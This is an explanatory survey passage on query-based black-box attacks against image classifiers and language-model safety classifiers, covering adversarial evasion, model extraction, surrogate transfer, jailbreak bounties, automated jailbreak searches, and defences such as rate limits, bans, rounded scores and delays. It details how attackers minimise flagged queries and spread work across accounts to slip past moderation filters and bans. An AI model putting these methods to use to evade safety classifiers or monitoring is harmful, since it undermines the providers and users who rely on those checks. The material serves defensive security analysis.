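*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared targeted attacks on an ImageNet network that differed in how much of the network's output the attacker could see. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label, about 234 times as many as with all the scores. The label-only median comes from 100 images and the other two from 1,000. The success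 rates were 99.2%, 93.6% and 90% respectively.

They also quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for a commercial detector of explicit images. At that price, the three median query counts would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480 per image.

Hiding a classifier's scores now hinders attackers less, because attacks that use only its labels have improved. The table gives the main results on ImageNet. The ZOO and natural evolution strategies attacks targeted the Inception v3 network, which is harder to fool than the ResNet-50 network that the other attacks targeted.

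| Attack | Access | Goal | Change to the image | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Scores | Chosen label, one hard image | No fixed limit | 3.9 million |
| Natural evolution strategies, 2018 | Scores | Chosen label | At most 0.05 per value | Median 11,550 |
| SimBA, 2019 | Scores | Any wrong label | Average distance 4 | Median 944 |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Scores | Any wrong label | At most 0.05 per value | Median 11 |
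| Boundary Attack, 2017 | Label only | Any wrong label | Average distance 6 | Average 123,407 |
| Natural evolution strategies, 2018 | Label only | Chosen label | At most 0.05 per value | Median 2.7 million |
| HopSkipJump, 2019 | Label only | Any wrong label | Median distance 10 | Median 1,752 |
| RayS, 2020 | Label only | Any wrong label | Median 0.03 per value | Median 328 |

SimBA, which uses scores, needed nearly three times as many queries as RayS, which uses only labels, although the two attacks measure changes to the input differently. Hiding scores still increases the number of queries an attacker needs, but a provider can't count on the 234-fold increase of 2018.

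### Counting flagged queries

For most of this period, researchers judged an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure when a filter can suspend accounts. Their cost formula simplifies the earlier model of accounts and bans. Every query has a basic cost, and each flagged query adds a further cost.

Existing attacks triggered many flags. In the ResNet-50 tests, a query counted as flagged if the network gave the original label. The median HopSkipJump attack made 1,752 queries, of which 953 (54%) were flagged. The share was 74% for RayS and 84% for Boundary Attack. Score-based attacks have an even higher share of flagged queries because they start from the blocked image and stop at the first success, so every query except the last is flagged. Square Attack, which averaged 73 queries, would trigger about 72 flags.

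Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the step that finds the boundary between an allowed picture and a blocked one. Suppose the attacker divides the line between the two pictures into 10,000 intervals. A binary search takes about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. The attacker can instead start at the allowed end and move one interval at a time until the first flag, which takes up to 10,000 queries but triggers only one flag. A compromise is to move in steps of 100 intervals until the first flag, then search the last 100 intervals one at a time. This takes at most about 200 queries and triggers at most two flags.

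The experiments compared the original and redesigned attacks on three tasks: ordinary ImageNet classification, separating dogs from everything else, and detecting explicit images. Each test used 500 images and allowed at most 1,000 flagged queries per image. The best redesigned version of each attack cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

The number of extra queries needed for this reduction varied greatly. For RayS on ImageNet, the published ratios imply that flagged queries fell from 244 to about 103, while total queries rose from 328 to about 390. Almost any attacker would accept 62 extra queries to avoid 141 flags. A version that used the two-stage search and stopped as soon as it found a good enough improvement reduced both flagged and unflagged queries.

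For attacks that minimise straight-line distance, the redesigned versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. HopSkipJump was the hardest to improve because 93% of its queries test random changes around the boundary, where about half are flagged whatever the attacker does. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these tests with careful distance measurements. This cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but raised unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.1 million. By their cost formula, the change lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. They estimate from the published rules of Facebook and X that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the change could raise or lower the attacker's total cost.

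### Attacks that account for both costs

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, criticise this approach for ignoring the number of unflagged queries. Their example is an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If a site closes an account after ten flags and allows each account 2,400 posts a day, the flagged queries use up ten accounts, but sending the unflagged ones in one day takes about 400.

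The example overstates the problem in two ways. The results of Debenedetti and colleagues imply about 180,000 unflagged queries per 100 flagged ones for the redesigned HopSkipJump, not a million. An account that reaches its daily limit can also continue the next day. Under the same rules, an attacker could run the redesigned attack in eight days with about 60 accounts, if they all posted at the full rate. The original attack would need about 95 accounts but could finish within a day, so for a patient attacker the extra queries mostly add time.

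Salmani and colleagues let the attacker set how much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one. If it is nine times worse, the attacker searches for the boundary by testing a point one tenth of the way from the allowed picture to the flagged one, instead of halfway. If both kinds of query are equally bad, this becomes a binary search. They also move the random tests of HopSkipJump and similar attacks slightly into the allowed region, so that fewer are flagged, and give each flagged answer more weight in the estimate.

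They tested the changes on 500 ImageNet photographs. When each flagged query counted as 1,000 unflagged ones, with a fixed limit on the total, their changes to HopSkipJump reduced the median distance from 23.7 to 12.3. When each flagged query counted as only two, it fell from 2.24 to 2.13. Their modified attacks also outperformed the redesigned HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues, even when only flagged queries counted. The method assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around each point, which may not be true of every model, and it adds a setting that the attacker may have to tune.

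The work of Salmani and colleagues suggests that penalizing flagged queries more heavily brings a defender diminishing returns. They prove a bound on the query total for the search step, counting each flagged query as c unflagged ones. The bound grows in proportion to c / log(c + 1). Raising c from 100 to 1,000 therefore raises the bound about 6.7-fold instead of tenfold, because the attacker switches to a more cautious search.

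### AI agents that attack published defences

Researchers designed all of these attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do similar work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, an agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its altered images reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

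The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. It broke 11 of the 51 research defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but only six or nine of the research defences (the paper gives both counts). Results on the simplified exercises were therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on real research code.

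Much of the difficulty came from the software. The best agent failed to get 20 of the 51 research defences running in the required form, which accounts for half of its 40 failures. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the machine learning library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At the higher price, a success rate of 11 in 51 means about $17 per broken defence. Both Claude models are far behind those available in late 2026, so 21% is better read as a minimum for current agents than as an estimate.

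These were white-box attacks, so the results don't show how many queries an agent would need against a remote service. They are more relevant to services that rely on published models or defences, because an attacker can study the code in advance. Carlini and colleagues also note that gradient-free methods can break many defences on their own, as Square Attack did with the MNIST network.

### What a local model leaves out

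When a network runs on the researcher's own machine, only the hardware limits the query rate. ZOO's 1,500 rounds, a total of 384,000 queries, took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, or roughly 320 queries a second. At Google Cloud's default limit of 1,800 requests a minute, the same queries would take more than three and a half hours. Ilyas and colleagues left time out of their comparison because it depends on the hardware, but it matters to an attacker facing a rate limit.

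Laboratory attackers can also send images that a service might not accept. An ordinary image file records each colour in 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004. ZOO's nudge of 0.0001 is about 40 times smaller and would be rounded away when the attacker saved the file. Debenedetti and colleagues think this rounding helps explain why a commercial detector was harder to evade than their local models.

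Many of the averages exclude failed attacks. With a distance limit of 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images against Inception v3 after using its full budget of 10,000 queries. Its average of 1,100 queries covers only the successes. Including the failures raises the average to about 1,700 queries per image attempted.

An attacker querying a local model also can't be banned. With the original version of RayS, an attacker could send all 244 flagged queries without interruption in the laboratory, but would lose 24 accounts on a site that closed each one at its tenth flag. The attacker could continue the search from a new account, since a ban doesn't erase what earlier queries revealed, but the query count doesn't include the cost of the accounts. The count also doesn't show whether the queries are varied or nearly identical, which a service can detect if it keeps a history.

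## Tests against services in operation

An attack on a commercial service involves network delays, charges for each query and a classifier whose details the company keeps secret. Researchers first measured such attacks in 2016, when Amazon, Google, BigML and other companies trained classifiers on customers' data and answered queries to them over the internet. One group copied classifiers hosted on these services, and another evaded them. Both groups attacked only classifiers they had set up in their own accounts, and reported their findings to the companies. The results show that the services' software allowed these attacks, but not whether a company would have noticed someone stealing a customer's model.

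### Copying classifiers from Amazon and BigML

Most of these services returned precise confidence scores, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much the scores give away. Amazon used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features like any linear classifier and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

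Anyone who receives p can undo the conversion, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals the total. An attacker can therefore find the n weights and the constant b with n + 1 queries, as with a filter that returns its exact total. With two features, an attacker needs three queries. If the input (0, 0) returns 0.27, the total is about −1, which is b. If (1, 0) returns 0.73, the total is about 1, so w₁ is about 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.12, the total is about −2, so w₂ is about −1.

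Copying a logistic model with two classes took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per thousand queries, so the largest model would have cost about six cents to copy. The attacks on the live services took more queries, partly because Amazon transformed the data before classifying it and the attackers had to work out how.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
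|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Income records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Each of the four copies agreed with its original on every input tested. The two Amazon attacks cost $0.07 and $0.15. The attacks spent most of their time waiting for answers, which took about 0.1 seconds each from Amazon and 0.5 seconds each from BigML.

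A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and gives the same answer for every input that ends up on the same branch. It has no weights to solve for, but the confidence score often differs between branches, so an attacker can use it to tell which branch an input reached. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features, which let the attacker explore the tree from the top down. For a tree trained on tax data, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Rejecting incomplete inputs would make copying take more queries, but it would also make the service less convenient for customers.

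Hiding the scores gave limited protection. When a service returned only labels, copying a linear model by Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, that would cost about 21 cents. Another method produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs after an average of 827 queries.

These models were small. A neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly, or five per parameter. At the same ratio, a network with 100 million parameters would take 500 million queries. This rough extrapolation suggests why attackers usually settle for approximate copies of larger models.

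An approximate copy of a model can still greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues considered an attack that reconstructs the faces of 40 people from a face recognition model trained on their photographs. Attacking the model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. They instead built a copy with 41,216 queries and ten hours of computing, then recovered all 40 faces from it.

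### Evasion through a surrogate model

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a copy of a classifier to evade the original. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online deep learning service. After 36 hours of training, the service provided a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels.

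The researchers then acted as an attacker who knew only that the classifier recognised digits. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind to label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. They made a copy of each image, changed it in the direction to which the surrogate was most sensitive, and asked MetaMind to label the copies too. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. Training the surrogate on random noise had not worked, probably because noise looks nothing like digits.

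The finished surrogate recognised only 67% of digits. But when Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 other digits to fool it, MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of them. With a surrogate that started from 150 MNIST digits, the rate rose to 84.24%. The alterations changed each pixel value by up to 0.3, six times the usual limit for photographs, though people could still read the digits.

The same approach worked on models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), those attacks needed labels for just 800 inputs.

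An input that fools the surrogate often fools the target because the two models have learned similar decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also found that the two models' gradients were correlated. Suppose that an image has three colour values, that the gradient of the target's violence score is (2, −1, 0), and that the surrogate's is (1.5, −0.5, 0.3). The gradients differ in size, but their signs match for the two colour values that affect the target's score. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score therefore lowers the target's score by 0.03, and the attacker can compute this step without querying the target. After many such steps on the surrogate, the image may cross both models' decision boundaries.

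The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports transfer between neural networks, logistic regression, decision trees and other types. Papernot and colleagues say the surrogate's design had a limited effect, although the share of altered digits that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs. A surrogate's accuracy did not reliably predict its usefulness. On traffic signs, one that was 60% accurate did about as well as two that were 71% accurate.

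An attacker who uses a surrogate sends few queries for a defender to limit or detect. The 6,400 training queries produced about 7,900 successful images, or less than one training query per success. After training, each altered image takes one query to submit. At a transfer rate of 79%, the classifier catches about one image for every four that pass. A detector that looks for many near-copies of the war-film frame will find only one version of it. The training queries are easier to notice because many are altered copies of one another, and because an attacker trying to learn a moderation filter's decision boundary has to send it some pictures that it blocks. But the attacker sends these queries before the attack, they need not include the picture the attacker wants to pass, and the attacker does not need more training queries to pass more pictures later.

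The results from 2016 are less alarming for services that classify photographs. Surrogates did badly in the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 in *ZOO*. The Google service in the early experiments was also a different product from Google Cloud Vision. Ilyas and colleagues point out that customers trained the earlier service on their own data, while Google trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own.

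Attacks that transfer from one model to another remain a concern for language models. A jailbreak is an input written to bypass a language model's safeguards. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small models with public weights and that also worked on the most advanced systems.

### How quickly a remote service answers

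An attacker without a surrogate model has to wait for the service to answer each query. *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) reports that a local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries a second, whereas a remote service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per query. A search of 1,000 queries that takes ten seconds on a local model therefore takes between 8 and 33 minutes against a remote service.

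Large services divide incoming queries among many machines (load balancing), so an attacker can save time by sending several queries at once. Wu and colleagues tested this on Google Cloud Vision, on a smaller commercial service called Imagga, and on DeepAPI, a service they had built on rented machines. The table gives the total waiting time divided by the number of queries.

| Queries sent together | Google Cloud Vision | Imagga | DeepAPI |
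|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 447 ms | 1,688 ms | 539 ms |
| 2 | 177 ms | 1,166 ms | 322 ms |
| 10 | 68 ms | 1,078 ms | 178 ms |
| 20 | 56 ms | 1,099 ms | 84 ms |

Google Cloud Vision answered queries about eight times as fast when Wu and colleagues sent 20 at once as when they sent one at a time. They sent the queries from eight processes on one computer, so their own setup may have limited the speed. An attacker with more machines could perhaps have gone faster, up to Google's rate limit. The 20 queries took 1.12 seconds, a rate of about 1,070 a minute, which is well below the current default limit of 1,800.

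Imagga took about 1.1 seconds per query whether it received two queries at once or 20. Wu and colleagues do not explain this. Imagga may have limited how many queries one customer could have in progress, or it may have had little capacity.

The timings show how much a cap on simultaneous queries could slow an attack. At the fastest measured pace, 100,000 queries take about an hour and a half on Google Cloud Vision and more than 30 hours on Imagga. If a cap slowed Google's service to Imagga's pace, someone who uploads one picture at a time would not notice, but a customer with a million photographs would wait nearly 13 days instead of 16 hours. If the cap applied to each account separately, an attacker with 20 accounts could send 20 times as many queries at once. If the whole service were slow, extra accounts would not help the attacker, but every other customer would have to wait too.

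Wu and colleagues only timed the commercial services and ran their attacks on DeepAPI instead, which offered three well-known ImageNet networks. Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries per image and change each colour value by at most 0.05. The simplest way to use simultaneous queries was to attack many images together, with one query in progress for each. This reduced the total time about fivefold on average, with no significant effect on the success rate or the number of queries. The speed-up depends on how many machines the service runs.

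To speed up the search on a single image, Wu and colleagues modified three attacks to test a batch of alterations at once and then combine the results. In their published examples, the modified attacks succeeded sooner. Even with such methods, the experiments took 120 hours for 100 images, and Wu and colleagues estimated that 1,000 images could take more than 50 days.

Attacks also succeeded less often against the remote service than against the same networks on a local machine. Square Attack had a lower success rate and needed more queries, and the success rate of Bandits, which estimates gradients, fell sharply. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting. It did far better in the tests by Guo and colleagues, which allowed much larger changes to individual pixels.

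One reason for the difference is that services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, including part of the attacker's changes. Another is that a service receives the original photograph and shrinks it, whereas laboratory attackers usually alter an image that already has the dimensions the network expects. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 20 times as many colour values as one of 224 by 224, so the attacker has more to search. The shrinking may also skip some pixels, and changing those has no effect on the answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated these attacks.

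Image services ordinarily compress and resize images, so the provider gets this protection without inconveniencing anyone. It is not a dependable defence, though, because an attacker who knows about these steps can make changes that survive them.

### Bounties on safety classifiers

Companies that run language models have tested their safety classifiers by paying people to break them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what users ask its Claude models and what the models answer, mainly to stop the models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from its own list of rules about what is allowed.

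The bounties were for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and none found one, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical.

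In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its Constitutional Classifiers system that needed less compute to public testing for a week. 339 people spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

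Anthropic notes that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and ran the test without its usual account controls, under which it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

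In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Share of ordinary queries refused |
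|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first stage of the final version uses the language model's internal calculations instead of running a separate model, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

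The evidence that the final version is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Testers found only one vulnerability in it, which is too few to estimate a rate. At the oldest version's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but one or none about 12% of the time if each query had the same independent chance of success. The difference from the two middle versions could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced some of the questions, changed the rewards and used the classifiers to guard different Claude models, so the classifier version was not the only difference between the tests.

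A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two earlier jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

### Automated search

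In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had bypassed two deployed safety classifiers. The reported totals were about $330 and 660,000 queries for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The search against Anthropic's classifiers used only about twice as many queries as the public bounty, in which 339 people found one universal jailbreak. The bounty's participants mostly worked separately, with about 885 chats each, whereas a program can devote all its queries to one search. Long hours of human testing are therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe against a program. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' bounty found no universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, but a footnote in the paper mentions that experts outside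 the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported that an automated system at Anthropic had beaten human participants in nearly every test and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours.

The figures of $330 and $210 cover only running the search and exclude the work of developing it. The UK AI Security Institute spent months on development and has withheld some details, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the work even with the institute's help. The expertise required is an obstacle for now, but an attacker has to develop the method only once, while the running cost recurs with each new target. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures.

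Other tests show that the time and money needed to break safeguards vary widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the expert time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested. It also reports little relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. An attacker who can use any capable model can choose the one that is easiest to break.

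A rate limit alone would not have stopped the institute's search. Even at Imagga's pace of one query every 1.1 seconds, 660,000 queries would take a little over eight days. Bans could have been a greater obstacle. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the research paper on this work, reports that the search triggered a relatively large number of flags. The institute ran it on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. According to the paper, ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. The paper recommends monitoring groups of queries as well as judging each one alone.

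The exemption could account for much of the low price. If the classifier flagged a tenth of the 660,000 queries, the company closed each account at its tenth flag, and a new account cost $1, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts and the bill would rise from $330 to about $6,900. If the classifier flagged half of the queries, the accounts alone would cost $33,000. These shares are illustrations, since the institute has not published the number of flags. The figures also depend on the attacker being able to keep opening accounts without the company connecting them.

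A classifier that rarely flags ordinary users makes strict bans easier to justify, but its flags are unlikely to be spread evenly among them. If the final version of Constitutional Classifiers flagged every customer's queries independently at the overall rate of 0.05%, someone who sent 1,000 queries would collect half a flag on average and almost never reach ten. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that the classifier built on the model's internal calculations flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did. A ban rule that hardly affects most customers could therefore still close the account of a working chemist or biologist.

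## Limits on query volume: provider rules, official guidance and surveys

How much a rate limit hinders an attacker depends largely on how many accounts the attacker can open.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds at most b tokens. Every query removes one token, and the service refuses queries while the bucket is empty. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full again. (These tokens are permissions to send a query. Companies also use the word for the pieces of text in which they measure a language model's input and output.) An account that starts with a full bucket can send at most

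b + rT

queries in time T, and n accounts can send n times as many.

If r is 1,000 queries a day and b is small enough to ignore, an attack that needs 100,000 queries takes 100 days on one account, or one day on 100 accounts.

The burst size b matters more as the number of accounts grows. If b is 100, the attack takes 99.9 days with one account and about 22 hours with 100 accounts. With 1,000 accounts, each sends only 100 queries, so the full buckets cover the whole attack without a refill. A large burst size lets ordinary customers upload a holiday album without errors, but it also lets an attacker with enough accounts ignore the refill rate. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which leaves almost no room for bursts.

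Some services instead reset a quota at a fixed time. Google resets the daily quotas for its Gemini language models at midnight Pacific time. A customer can use up one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after, unless a per-minute limit prevents it.

Rate limits and bans hinder different attacks. If an attack makes Q queries, of which F are flagged, and the provider closes an account at its k-th flag, then

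accounts needed = the larger of Q / (b + rT) and F / k.

In the earlier cost example, the classifier flagged half of 100,000 queries and the provider closed each account at its tenth flag. Each account lasted about 20 queries, so a cap of 1,000 queries a day per account would have made no difference. If the attacker cuts the flagged share to 0.1%, they need only ten accounts when bans are the only limit, but 100 to finish in a day under the cap. A rate limit therefore adds most to the cost of model extraction and other attacks that trigger few flags.

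### What providers allow

Published limits range from a few dozen queries a day to thousands a minute. Free malware scanners have some of the strictest limits. VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API* gives a limit of four requests a minute and 500 a day for free use, and OPSWAT's *Throttling* gives the limits for MetaDefender Cloud, a similar service. The table shows how long one customer would take to make 100,000 queries at each limit.

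| Service | Who shares the limit | Limit | Time for 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDefender Cloud, free | One user | 45 scans a day | 6 years |
| VirusTotal, free | One account | 500 requests a day | 200 days |
| MetaDefender Cloud, standard paid licence | One user | 75 requests a minute | 22 hours |
| Google Cloud Vision, label detection | One project | 1,800 images a minute | 56 minutes |
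| Claude Fable 5.2, lowest standard limit | One organisation | 4,000 requests a minute | 25 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest standard limit | One organisation | 13,000 requests a minute | 8 minutes |

A paid licence for MetaDefender Cloud cuts the time needed for an attack from six years to 22 hours, so the strict limits on free users mainly hinder attackers who will not pay or open more accounts.

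The times for Claude are too short for most real queries, because Anthropic also limits the amount of text. At the lowest standard limit, Claude Fable 5.2 accepts 500,000 input tokens a minute. At 1,000 tokens per query, that allows 500 queries a minute, so 100,000 queries take three hours and 20 minutes. A search as long as the UK AI Security Institute's, with 660,000 queries, would take 22 hours. It could take longer for new customers, who may start with lower limits until they have a history of use. Anthropic describes those lower limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

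A limit on requests may also allow more inputs than it appears to. Google Cloud counts each image toward its label detection quota, but its general quota for image analysis counts requests, and one request can contain up to 16 images. For a feature with no quota of its own, 1,800 requests a minute could carry 28,800 images. By contrast, the default quota for recognising celebrities is zero, so customers need Google's permission to use that feature.

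Providers set separate limits for customers who need many answers but can wait for them. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in a single batch and limits each customer's queue to between 200,000 and 500,000 requests. Google allows 100 batches at a time for Gemini. These limits suit both a company sorting a large archive and an attacker trying to extract a model.

Providers usually raise customers' limits as they spend more. OpenAI has three paid tiers, based on total credit purchases. Google moves a Gemini customer to its second tier once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to its third after $1,000 and 30 days. An attacker can't shorten the wait by renting more machines, but the 30-day waits for a hundred accounts can run at the same time.

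Providers may refuse requests when a customer's use grows suddenly, even if it is below the ordinary limits. Anthropic lets use of a model rise each minute to one step above its recent peak. OpenAI advises customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. This delay is minor for a patient attacker, but it is a greater obstacle to someone who steals a large customer's account during a quiet period and tries to use its full allowance at once.

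The photo-sharing site from the war-film example has to set its own limits. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and their projects, so all of the site's uploaders share one allowance. A single uploader who floods the site could exhaust that allowance and leave it unable to check anyone's pictures. OpenAI advises its customers to cap each user's activity by the day, week or month, and to block users who exceed the cap or refer them for manual review.

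Customers who exceed a volume limit usually get an error message and have to wait. A customer who reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap has to wait until the next month or obtain a higher cap. Bans depend more on what a customer sends or whether the customer breaks other rules. VirusTotal, for example, forbids people to register several accounts to get around its limits.

Published rules show policy, not effect. VirusTotal's prohibition hinders an attacker only if VirusTotal can link the accounts.

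Strict limits also hinder honest customers. In *Is tier 1 for kindergarten?*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone whose app reads text aloud complains about a limit of 50 requests a day. One person can make 10 or 20 requests in a session, so three users can lock the app until the next day. This is a single complaint, but the same arithmetic would apply to any small business whose customers share one quota.

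### Prices and spending caps

Raising the price per query added only 18% to the cost of the earlier attack, in which accounts were the main expense. It has a larger effect on extraction. If an attacker needs 100,000 queries at $0.001 each and only 100 accounts at $1 each, the total is $200. A tenfold increase in the query price raises the total to $1,100. Honest customers would also pay ten times as much, so the provider has to decide whether protecting the model is worth losing some of them.

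A photo-sharing site can't limit queries by charging for them if uploading is free. If it pays for its classifier, it also pays for the attacker's queries. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, uses the term "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* for attacks that deliberately run up such bills.

A spending cap limits the damage when criminals steal an account and leave its owner to pay. MITRE cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that thieves could run up as much as $46,000 a day on a single Claude model. At that rate, an account with Anthropic's lowest monthly cap, $500, would stop working after about 16 minutes. The cap can also shut down an honest customer's service in a busy month. Google uses a shorter window for some Gemini customers, who can spend $10 in any ten minutes on the first paid tier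 and $200 on the higher ones. A customer who hits that limit can try again after a short wait.

### Hidden and rounded scores

Hiding confidence scores increases the number of queries an evasion attack needs, though by less than it once did. It can also increase the number of accounts the attacker needs, since more queries usually trigger more flags.

Rounding the scores is a compromise, and its effect depends on the image's starting score. In the earlier example with three colour values, the image had a violence score of 0.83, and the attacker's four test versions scored 0.84, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.80. Rounding to two decimal places would change nothing. Rounding to one gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The first direction now seems to have no effect, but the second still seems to raise the score, so the attacker takes the same step as before. If the image had started at 0.80, all four scores would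 have rounded to 0.8, and the attacker would have learned nothing and had to try larger changes or more directions.

OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its guidance on AI security, recommends giving users no more precision than their task requires. It warns that attackers can still estimate confidence by submitting similar inputs and watching when the answer changes, and that the defence is fragile if used alone.

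Hiding scores affects some legitimate users more than others. Someone posting a photograph rarely needs its violence score, so a site can hide the number with almost no harm to that user. The site itself needs scores from its supplier to choose a threshold. A doctor using a diagnostic model may need to know the model's confidence, and OWASP accepts that such a system should show some measure of it, perhaps rounded.

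### Delayed answers

Delaying each answer lengthens the attack, which gives the provider more time to find and close the accounts involved. The delay adds no charge to the attacker's bill.

RayS, the label-only attack that needed a median of 328 queries, would take nearly two weeks if the attacker sent them one at a time and waited an hour for each answer. Extra accounts would do little to shorten the search, although the attacker could work on many pictures at once. The delay hardly affects extraction, since all the answers arrive just an hour late.

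A site that delays its decisions has to delay both approvals and rejections. If approved pictures appeared within seconds, an attacker would soon know that a missing picture had failed. Delaying only the doubtful cases would reveal which pictures were close to the decision boundary.

Delays also make every honest user wait. An hour's wait might be acceptable for a photograph in an online archive, but not for a message in a conversation. OWASP notes that even ordinary rate limits may be unsuitable for emergency dispatch or security systems that must check all traffic.

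### Identity and payment checks

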